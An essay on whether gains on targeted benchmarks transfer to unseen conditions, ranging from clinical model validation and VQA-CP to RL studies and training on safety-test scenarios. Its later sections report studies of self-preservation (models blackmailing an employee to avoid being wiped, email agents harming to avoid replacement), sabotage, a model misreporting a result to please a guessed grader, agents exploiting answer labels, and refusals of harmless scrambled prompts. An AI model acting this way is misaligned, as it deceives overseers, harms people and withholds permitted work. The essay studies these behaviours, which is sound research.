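Medical researchers have debated this for years. Many medical journals ask for external validation, which means showing that a prediction model works at hospitals other than the one where it was built. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that this demand often produces systems that are mediocre at many hospitals when they could have been good at one.

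Futoma and colleagues imagine a large hospital, A, that builds a system to flag patients at high risk of a contagious bowel infection. The system helps staff prevent outbreaks, so a rural partner, hospital B, adopts it. It performs poorly there because A has a programme to control antibiotic use and B has none. Futoma and colleagues ask whether A should therefore stop using the system, and answer "of course not". But they insist that a model must keep working over time where it is used, so A would have to update the system if it ended its antibiotic programme.

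*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a procedure. Each hospital first tests the model on its own past records. The hospital then runs the model in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to clinicians, and compares them with what happened. It tunes the model on these local data and repeats the checks for as long as the model is in use. Youssef and colleagues point out that a model for predicting readmissions would be suspicious if it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between them. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, whose developer announced, after criticism of the model's local performance, that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

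Evidence from intensive care supports the local approach. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often predicted better than complex ones trained elsewhere. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain more generally that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so one successful validation can't show that a model will work elsewhere or in the future. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) have since argued for local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, published in *Nature Medicine*.

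Local validation is hardest for the hospitals with the least data. If a small hospital runs a model silently on 200 patients and it catches eight of the ten who develop the condition, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If the hospital then tunes the model on those 200 patients, it needs more patients to test whether the tuning helped. The problem is worse for rare conditions, and *Artificial Intelligence in Predictive Healthcare*, a review of the field, lists early sepsis among the events with too few examples for good training or evaluation. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that leaving out data-poor regions may perpetuate global health inequity. If every rich hospital tunes a model for itself, nobody may have much reason to build one that works for the rest.

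As a partial answer, defenders of local models suggest sharing the method so that each hospital can apply it to its own data. Nigam Shah, one of Youssef's co-authors, calls this sharing recipes in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). Futoma and colleagues add that a model may transfer well to a neighbouring hospital with similar practices. But a hospital without enough records or staff to follow the recipe still gets nothing from it. Both groups also accept that some models should work everywhere, and Shah gives the example of a model based on biology alone.

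A locally accurate model can also be dangerous in the hospital it was built for. Futoma and colleagues cite a known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that learns from such records that asthma means low risk will predict correctly as long as the intensive treatment continues. But if the hospital uses the model to decide who needs that treatment, patients with asthma may lose the care that kept their death rate low. Testing the model on past records or in silent mode would not reveal this danger, because in both cases doctors are still treating patients as before. Futoma and colleagues therefore want hospitals to ask whether a model is right for the right reasons, as well as how often it is right.

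### When the test stands for something wider

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients is at least testing the job it wants done. Many other tests are only a proxy for the job. Suppose a language school estimates how many of 20,000 common words a student knows by asking about 100 of them. A student who knows 12,000 should get about 60 right. If the student finds the list and learns the 40 missing words, the score rises to 100 and the estimate to 20,000, but the student knows only 12,040 words. The extra 40 are useful, and a traveller who needed only those 100 words would have spent the time well, but the school can no longer use the list to measure vocabulary.

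This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A simple model shows how it happens. Let a score be the sum of general ability $a$ and preparation for the particular test $p$, and suppose the two are independent. Across many models, the correlation between score and ability is

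$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_p^2}},$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_p$ are the standard deviations of ability and preparation. If ability varies by 5 points and preparation by 2, the correlation is 0.93. If some developers begin to prepare heavily and preparation varies by 10 points, it falls to 0.45, even though no model has become any worse.

Goodhart's law is too strong as worded, since an engineer can tune a lift to pass its acceptance test without making the test less reliable. How much tuning damages a test depends on how far someone can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. A developer can also train on one test and measure on another, provided somebody pays for the second test and keeps it out of training.

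### A test of the unknown that became known

Teney and colleagues' own example is VQA-CP, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about pictures. In the original 2015 question set, the answer to most questions beginning "Is there a" was "yes", so a model could do well by guessing from the words alone. A later version, VQA v2, made the answers more balanced by pairing each question with two pictures that call for different answers. VQA-CP deliberately splits the VQA v2 questions so that the answers common in training are uncommon in the test. A model that relies on guessing would then fail, as it might in the real world when circumstances change.

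Researchers knew how the VQA-CP test had been built, and many designed their methods around it. VQA-CP also had no validation set, so almost all of them chose settings by their test scores. Teney and colleagues showed what this made possible with a program that never looks at the picture. It counts how often each answer goes with each type of question in training, then guesses at random with the odds inverted. If 90% of the training answers are "yes", it answers "no" 90% of the time. If 90% of the test answers are "no", it is right $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time.

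On the real test, this program got 83% of the yes/no questions right, against 73% for the best published method in the comparison. On questions with a number as the answer, it scored 49%, against 31%. It was almost always wrong on open-ended questions, which have too many possible answers to guess.

They also trained a proper model with a tunable penalty for giving the right answer when shown the wrong picture, which discourages guessing from the words.

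| Penalty | Test, all questions | Test, open-ended questions | Ordinary questions held out from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Moderate | 51.2% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| Strong | 55.4% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

A researcher who tuned on the overall test score would choose the strong penalty and report a gain of nearly 17 points, enough to beat every published method in the comparison. But with that penalty, the model hardly improved on the open-ended questions and lost over ten points on ordinary ones. The researcher would have rejected the moderate penalty, which gave a small but more believable improvement on the open-ended questions.

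Most researchers missed the loss on ordinary questions because they checked for it only after retraining their models on VQA v2. The answers in that dataset are more balanced, so a method that works by inverting the odds does little harm there.

The same tuning would be sensible for a customer whose pictures followed the inverted pattern, just as model A suits a factory with few new parts. But VQA-CP uses that pattern to represent a change that a developer could not foresee, not any customer's pictures. Researchers who tuned on it were preparing for one change they already knew about. Safety tests often also represent situations that developers can't fully predict.

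Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on both kinds of question, with 8,000 ordinary ones held out from training. They also recommend concentrating on open-ended questions, because the answers are hard to guess. For future benchmarks, they suggest several test sets that depart from the training data in different ways and to different degrees, so that a trick exploiting one kind of change would fail on the others.

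## Do gains on a targeted test carry over to unseen conditions?

Gains from targeted training usually carry over almost in full to new questions of the same kind. They shrink as the cases become less like those in training, and on very different cases they can vanish or turn into small losses.

It helps to write transfer as a fraction. If training raises the score on the targeted test by $G_t$ points and the score on an unseen test by $G_u$ points, the share of the gain that carries over is

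$$T=\frac{G_u}{G_t}.$$

A value of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none of it did, and a negative value means the training lowered performance elsewhere.

Calculating $T$ takes four scores, one before and one after the training on each test, but many comparisons have only the two later scores. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 80% on a familiar test and from 35% to 65% on an altered version. Both scores rose by 30 points, so $T$ is 1. The model scored 15 points lower on the altered version both before and after the training because that version is harder, but a reader who saw only the later scores could mistake the gap for overfitting.

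### New questions from the same benchmark

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions with reinforcement learning on its test questions. They used two open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and rewarded correct final answers. Three of the four benchmarks covered mathematics (MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler), and the fourth, HeadQA, covered healthcare. They ran every model on the official test ten times and averaged the results.

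They call the model trained on the test questions the oracle. If $P_{\text{test}}$ is its accuracy on the test and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy of the model trained on the training questions, the Oracle Performance Gap is

$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}.$$

For the larger model, the table shows almost no gap, so practising on the actual test questions gave the oracle almost no advantage.

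| Benchmark | Before training | After RL on training questions | After RL on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

The smaller model's largest gap was 1.1%. Chen's team also found small gaps with a different training algorithm, with a Llama model, and on three more benchmarks outside mathematics.

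Chen and colleagues conclude that a held-out test no longer shows whether reinforcement learning generalises. But their results also fit a more favourable reading, that the gain carries over completely to new questions of the same kind. The oracle was trained on the MATH questions and still got a quarter of them wrong, so it is a weak upper limit.

The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain why. It only compares the model's own attempts, five at a time in this experiment, and never shows the model the correct answer. Training on the test therefore mostly strengthened methods the model could already use some of the time, and the model could practise those equally well on the training questions.

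Some of the gain may not have come from better reasoning. On HeadQA, the 7-billion-parameter model started below the smaller one (52.2% against 55.0%), which is odd for a larger model from the same series. Training on only a tenth of the questions then produced 90% of its eventual gain. These results would make sense if the model had been losing points for something simple, such as the form of its answers.

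For contrast, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce solutions that someone else has written. With this method, the gap on MATH was 34.6% for the larger model. However, this gap is weak evidence of how well a model generalises, because training had lowered the scores of both versions being compared. The model scored 68.8% before any training, while the oracle scored 64.2% and the version trained on worked solutions scored 42.0%.

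A held-out split can miss overfitting to a quirk that runs through the whole benchmark. Suppose every answer in an arithmetic benchmark happens to be a whole number. A model that learns to round its results will gain as much on the held-out questions as on the training ones, because a random split leaves the same quirk in both sets. The model will fail on questions with answers such as 2.5, but only questions from outside the benchmark can reveal this.

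### Harder problems, distant problems and new rules

Chen and colleagues then looked for such failures. The MATH problems have five difficulty levels, so the researchers trained one model on each level and tested every model on all five. On the easiest problems, the model trained at that level beat the average of the other four by 2.6 points. On the hardest, the lead was 9.1 points. Training on hard problems carried over well to easy ones, but less well the other way round.

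An overall score would have hidden this, because the five models' averages all fell between 78.6% and 80.1%. At its own level, each model had the advantage of being tested on problems it had trained on. That probably accounts for only a small part of the 9.1 points, since the oracle gained little from the same advantage.

To measure distance directly, the researchers used embeddings to group 44,785 problems by meaning. They trained each model on 2,000 problems from one tight cluster, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each set further from that cluster than the last.

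| Distance from the training problems | Gain, 3B model (points) | Gain, 7B model (points) | Share of the 7B model's nearest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | +2.25 | +7.25 | 100% |
| 2 | +1.25 | +6.50 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.00 | +5.00 | 69% |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.25 | 17% |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 | −34% |

These results are the clearest available evidence that transfer fades with distance, and they include the scores from before training that most comparisons lack. The losses in the last row are less certain because, on 80 problems, 2.5 points is two problems and 3.75 points is three. If the trained and untrained models gave different results on eight of the 80, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 3.5 points. The steady decline in both models is more convincing, although both were tested on the same problems. Developers would also normally train on a far broader set than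 a cluster of 2,000 similar problems.

The last experiment replaced a real mathematical rule with an invented one. For example, the instructions might put addition and subtraction before multiplication, so that $2+3\times4$ equals 20 instead of 14. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one case, the model applied the usual order of operations instead of the new one.

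Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so unsolvable problems explain little of the fall. But the researchers reported no results for the models before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether that training made them worse at following strange rules or they were already just as bad at it.

### Small edits to coding tasks

Lo and Lo (2026) built MaxxBench by editing 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never contributed to the public projects, which limits contamination. Each edit changes a requirement or the starting code, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and adjusts the hidden tests to match.

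*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the edited ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%, a drop of 15.8 points. These figures come from four runs of each original task and two of each edited one. The paper treats the drops as a sign that the models may have overfitted to particular benchmarks.

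They may have, but an extra requirement can lower any agent's score. Suppose an agent has never practised for DeepSWE, solves 80% of the original tasks, and also meets the extra requirement in about four out of five of those. It would solve roughly 65% of the edited tasks, a drop as large as the ones observed. The two models' scores also fell by similar amounts, although only Kimi K3.1 Pro is known to recite another benchmark's hidden rules.

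Older models could help settle the question. A model released before DeepSWE existed could not have been trained for it, so if such a model lost just as many points, the edits make the tasks harder. The drop matters to someone choosing an agent in either case, because a programmer who asks for lowercase filenames needs the agent to use them.

### Scrambled mathematics problems

Problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, have been a standard test for reasoning models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered the 2024 and 2025 problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. A few changed the wording, for example by inserting "not not" before a number or defining "most" to mean "least". Most scrambled the text. One reversed the letters of every word, another wrote the problem in a zigzag across several lines, and another alternated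 the problem's words with those of a different problem. The prompt explained the decoding rule where one was needed.

Averaged over all 13, accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, fell by 47% and 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attacks.

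The researchers argue that the open-weight models had overfitted to the usual way of presenting problems. That may be part of the explanation, but all the models did fairly well with the changes in wording. The open-weight models did very badly when they had to work letter by letter, which is hard for models that read text in tokens of several letters each. When the researchers wrote the text in lines running alternately left and right, Qwen3 solved 16% of the 2024 problems and Gemini 99%. When they wrote it up and down in columns, Qwen3 solved about 1% and even Gemini only 65%.

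An answer also counted as wrong if the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, and decoding the problem uses up tokens before the model starts on the mathematics. The experiment therefore tests both mathematics and puzzle-reading, and a model can fail at the puzzle-reading even if its skill at AIME doesn't depend on how the problems are phrased. Someone who will only type problems normally can ignore most of the result.

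Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary use, in which a student may well paste in a whole homework sheet. Mathematics benchmarks usually pose one problem at a time, but this experiment put several unrelated problems into one prompt, without changing their wording, and scored only the answer to the last. Every open-weight model they tested did worse on that problem when others came before it, while the commercial models were less affected.

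### A new version of the same test

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, provides a larger comparison. Its FrontierCode benchmark tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's changes. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives eight models' scores on the benchmark's previous and new versions. The table's last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall (points) | Share of score kept |
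|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 44% |

The new test is harder by design, so the last column can't be read simply as a measure of how much each company had prepared for the old one. On average, the new test's reference solutions change about two-thirds more files and nearly twice as many lines, and its codebases are a quarter larger. It also has 43% more blocking criteria, and a solution that misses any of these requirements scores zero.

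By a rough calculation, the blocking criteria alone could lower the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 by about 13 points each. If scores behaved like pass rates, and all the criteria were independent and equally hard, 43% more of them would turn a score of $s$ into $s^{1.43}$. Opus would drop from 54.6% to 42%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 31%. Opus actually lost less than this, while Kimi K3 lost about twice as much.

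The other half could have an innocent cause. Cognition added criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place, and weaker models may struggle more with these criteria and with larger changes. Or some developers may have trained on tasks that resembled the old version more than the new one. Such training could explain SWE-2's drop from third place to sixth, but so could SWE-2 being good at small changes and poor at large ones. Without scores from before the models' training, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

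Two other results on coding suggest that transfer is limited. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites Shibaev and colleagues, who found that optimising on one coding benchmark brought only limited gains on others. This is more direct evidence than a drop in score between two tests, because it measures the effect of the optimisation itself. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites SpecBench, in which Zhao and colleagues compared an agent's results on tests it could see while working and on tests it could not. The gap grew with the size of the task. Visible tests leave more behaviour unchecked in a large program, so an agent can more easily pass them without finishing the job.

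### Gains on other tasks

Some of the best evidence that targeting helps beyond the targeted test comes from pretraining. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmarks' training examples and trained models on the highest-ranked ones. They trained more than 500 models of different sizes to compare this method with other ways of choosing data. Their method matched the performance of a strong existing data set with less than half the computing power and improved results on nine of ten tasks.

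They then chose documents to match a varied set of benchmarks, none of which were used for scoring. The resulting models did as well as or better than those trained on the rival data sets, so choosing data for one broad group of tasks didn't reduce ability on another. However, the gains were largest when the target and the test matched.

When the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed Tülu 3, a set of open models released in 2024, it checked for transfer by choosing data and settings using one group of benchmarks and keeping a separate group for the final evaluation. Many of the unseen benchmarks tested the same skill as one in the first group. For instance, the first group included IFEval, which tests whether responses satisfy 25 kinds of checkable constraint, such as a minimum number of words, and the team wrote an unseen counterpart with new constraints.

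In a follow-up, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin and colleagues tested models on 58 new constraints and found that most of the models had strongly overfitted to the familiar ones. A model might reliably write at least 300 words when asked, yet fail at an equally simple request it had not practised. Reinforcement learning on a wider range of constraints improved performance on the new ones.

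Ai2 also set some benchmarks aside while developing Olmo 3 in 2025. This keeps developers from tuning the model to those benchmarks, but test questions can still end up in the training data, as copies of ZebraLogic did in Olmo 3's, so the data needs a separate check. The protection against tuning also weakens once the team has seen the results and starts on the next model.

Studies of reinforcement learning across subjects have given mixed results. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 problems in six areas. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from other areas, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed training on problems of the same kind. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining data contain plenty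 of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in one area can draw out abilities that already exist in another.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had improved little in other areas. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, and the results depended on the training method. Copies trained by reinforcement learning did well across other areas, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general ability.

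Hu and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared existing models with the versions they were trained from, and also trained their own models, each in a single area. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on tasks similar to those used in training, but gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could disappear where the reasoning followed a different pattern.

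Across the industry, models tend to get better at many things together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension of general capability accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. This could be because training for one task helps with all the others. But the same pattern would appear if companies trained for all the popular benchmarks at once, or if the companies with the most computing power did everything better.

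### An older lesson from tuning solvers

Researchers met the same problem years ago when they tuned solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Engineers use them for tasks such as checking chip designs. A solver may have dozens of settings, and an automatic configurator searches for the combination that solves a set of training problems fastest.

Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, describe a case where gains carried over very well. They tuned 75 settings of a solver called Clasp on 484 puzzles about placing rooks on a chessboard, then tested the resulting settings on 351 others. The rank correlation between training and test results was 0.99, where 1 means that the combinations of settings ranked in the same order on both sets and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

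Tuning another solver, Lingeling, on a mixture of industrial problems made it faster on the training set, but the improvement did not carry over to the test set. Across the tuned combinations of settings, the rank correlation between training and test performance was only 0.15. Tuning on a mixture can fail because no single combination may suit all the problems. But the test problems were also harder, because the test set contained the problems that reference solvers had failed to finish in time and the training set contained the rest. The mixture, the jump in difficulty, or both could explain the failure.

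Gains can fail to carry over even when the problem stays the same. Many solvers make random choices, controlled by a number called a seed. When Eggensperger and colleagues tuned a solver on one problem with one seed, it did extremely well with that seed but badly on the same problem with others. Tuning with 10 or 100 seeds was slower but produced settings that worked better with new seeds.

In 2012, they also found settings for a solver called Glucose that seemed to set a new speed record. The settings had triggered a bug that made Glucose report some solvable problems as unsolvable. Testing on held-out problems would not have exposed the bug unless someone also checked the answers, because the bug made Glucose look fast on those problems too.

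For mixed problems, they point to methods that keep several solver configurations and choose between them for each case. This is similar to the factory using one model for known parts and another for new ones.

### A habit that carried over

Training can also spread unwanted habits. LatchBio found that Kimi K3 discussed how a task had been set or would be marked in about 61% of its runs on biology benchmarks. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, between 10% and 14% for the GPT-5.6 models, and zero for Grok 4.5.

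The wording of the tasks might have prompted Kimi K3 to reason about being evaluated, so LatchBio compared two versions of a set of biosecurity tasks. In the first, the instructions told the agent to save its answer in a file with "eval" in its name. In the second, the testers removed every mention of evaluation and asked the agent to write "finished" when it was done. Kimi K3 reasoned about being evaluated in 26% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second. It referred to a grader, and sometimes to a reference solution, though it had been told about neither.

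The habit affected some of its answers. In one run, Kimi K3's analysis found that the top-scoring DNA pattern scored 17.49, but the model reported 17.45, the score of the pattern it guessed the task's author had in mind. A scientist who asked the same question would have received an answer based on that guess instead of the top score from the analysis.

LatchBio detected these runs by searching for key phrases, including some that a biologist might use innocently, such as "synthetic data". The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Runs that mentioned evaluation tended to score lower and used about four times as many tokens. Thinking about the grader may have wasted effort, or hard tasks may have caused both the long reasoning and the low scores. Nobody outside Moonshot knows which part of training produced the habit.

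This kind of behaviour may sometimes be easy to fix. *Identical Runs, Different Results* describes a 2026 study in which a user watched only an agent's score on a public file of labelled examples and kept pressing the agent to raise it. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the researchers found 403 runs in which the agent exploited the file, and stronger models did so more often. Telling the agents not to use the public labels mostly stopped the exploitation, but such an instruction works only when the user knows which shortcut to forbid.

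### When to expect transfer

Several conditions make transfer more likely, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Transfer is more likely when | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The new cases resemble the training cases | Strong: it appears in solvers, in mathematics and across subjects | No agreed way to measure resemblance before running the test |
| The training cases are varied | Fairly strong: wider sets of seeds, constraints and target benchmarks all helped | The experiments used small models or simple programs |
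| The training cases are at least as hard as the new ones | Moderate: training on hard mathematics helped with easy problems more than the reverse | One study of two small models, and a solver test that changed the mixture too |
| The model learns from rewards and not by imitating solutions | Moderate: a controlled comparison on one model supports it | The result may depend on the quality of the solutions |
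| The model already knows the new subject from pretraining | Limited: it fits the results in six subject areas | Nobody varied the pretraining to check |
| The reward is hard to earn by a shortcut | Limited: there are clear cases of failure without it | Few studies measure transfer before and after closing a shortcut |
| The model is one of the strongest available | Weak: leading models lost less on scrambled problems and on the new FrontierCode | These models also differ in size, data and training, and most have no "before" scores |

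Resemblance is the best-supported condition, but also the one developers can rely on least when they don't know the future cases. Variety is more useful in practice, because developers can add different kinds of task without knowing exactly which ones users will bring. It somewhat reduces a small model's accuracy on the original target, and the experiments so far don't show how much variety a given product needs.

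## Does training on safety-test scenarios make a model safer?

Training a model on close copies of a safety test makes it behave better on that test, but in the best-documented case it barely improved the model's behaviour elsewhere. Training on a different kind of situation, with answers that explain why one action is better than another, improved behaviour both on the test and elsewhere.

A safety test puts a model in a few invented situations to find out how it would behave in situations nobody can list. If the developer trains the model on the situations it failed, the model may learn to pass those but behave as badly as before everywhere else. The test would then show no failures, and the developer would lose the evidence that the model has a problem.

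Goodhart's law applies to capability tests too, but users soon notice code that doesn't run. They may never notice that an agent altered a record and reported success, so a safety test may be the only chance to find the fault.

### Near-copies of the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. The model can accept being wiped or threaten to expose the affair.

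*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. The researchers used three tests that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average.

The researchers began by training on near-copies of the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and finds an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

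To improve the answers, the researchers then collected new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and act openly. They removed the instruction before training, so that Sonnet 4 would learn to respond that way without it. In one of the plain transcripts, a model that assesses damage to fishing boats takes a single sentence to rule out sabotaging a rival system. In one of the improved ones, a model notes that changing performance data would be falsification and decides to object openly to an unfair comparison. Training on improved transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%.

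In the last data set, a user faced a dilemma and asked the model for advice, and the model itself faced no such temptations. For example, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks how far to let automatic defences act without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, asks what went wrong in an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. This data set worked as well as the largest set of near-copies, with one twenty-eighth of the text.

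| Training data | Size (tokens) | Harmful actions on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies with plain good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### Behaviour outside the test

Anthropic also ran an automated assessment for a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on it, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

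Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, none of which had trained on the near-copies. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment on Sonnet 4 is better evidence of the near-copies' effect.

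Even that experiment doesn't show that training on situations unlike the tests is enough. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate on the three tests was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the near-copies, so the two data sets differed in the quality of their answers as well as in their situations. Rewritten near-copies might have generalised better than the originals.

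The advice data was also closer to the test than it looks. To produce the dilemmas, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They changed the setting and the model's role but still targeted the same fault.

They also compared many versions of their data by scores on the three tests, which is a form of test-set tuning. Lucky selection could explain a difference of a percentage point or two, but not a fall from 22% to 1%. It could easily affect the choice between two good data sets, which is one reason to give the wider assessment more weight.

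### What a demonstration leaves open

Training on examples of good behaviour may generalise poorly to new situations because the examples fit more than one rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using two copies of a small Llama model. They first trained one copy on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

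A model that refuses to blackmail Kyle might likewise have learned to respect legitimate decisions, or only to leave Kyle alone. Both rules give the same result on the blackmail test, and a thousand more versions of that test would not show which one the model had learned.

Li and colleagues applied the same method to a set of tests in which an email agent can do harm to avoid replacement. They first trained the models on documents about why fear of shutdown can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify every means, then on short conversations that demonstrated good behaviour, with no tools and no company email. Harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

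Explanations also made the models less likely to misuse their own rules by citing a safety policy to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases after training on the rules alone, 12% when the researchers split the rules into more detailed ones, and 2% when they explained the values behind the rules.

These documents, like Anthropic's advice data, targeted the subject of the test but not its form. More demonstrations may also make up for missing explanations. When Li and colleagues increased the training conversations to as many as 80,000, Qwen3 came close to zero on the test even without the documents, as long as the conversations included written reasoning. They say harder tests are needed to tell the two methods apart at that scale.

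### Can a developer tell a narrow fault from a broad one?

Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly on test scenarios when the problem is narrow, such as a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). Passing the test is then most of what the developer wants, as with the lift engineer's acceptance check. But they regard blackmail in the test as a sign of a much broader failure, which training on the test would probably leave in place.

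The distinction is sound, but a developer can use it only if it knows which kind of fault the model has. Anthropic did not know at first, and its researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail: the safety training had accidentally rewarded it, some other part of training had spread it, or the safety training had gaps. They concluded that gaps were the cause only after a series of experiments. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent.

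The obvious check is to train a model on one set of scenarios and test it on another, but the result can be ambiguous. Suppose a model trained not to blackmail still commits sabotage as often as before. Blackmail and sabotage could be separate, narrow faults, in which case the developer has fixed one of them. They could also be signs of the same broad fault, in which case the training has suppressed only one sign of it.

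A better check is to train on something that resembles neither test. If blackmail and sabotage both become rarer, they probably have something in common. Training on the advice data improved results on Anthropic's three tests and its wider assessment, which is good evidence that the fault was broad. But if neither rate falls, the training may have failed, and the developer learns little about how broad the fault is.

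Searching the training data for a cause may not help either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted habits in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in the same kind of scenario. They traced the blackmail largely to the teacher model, which wrote the answers Gemini was trained to imitate. Replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with a different teacher's removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts from training did not. Training on the remaining answers evidently also produced the habit, although filtering had not detected it in them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data were responsible.

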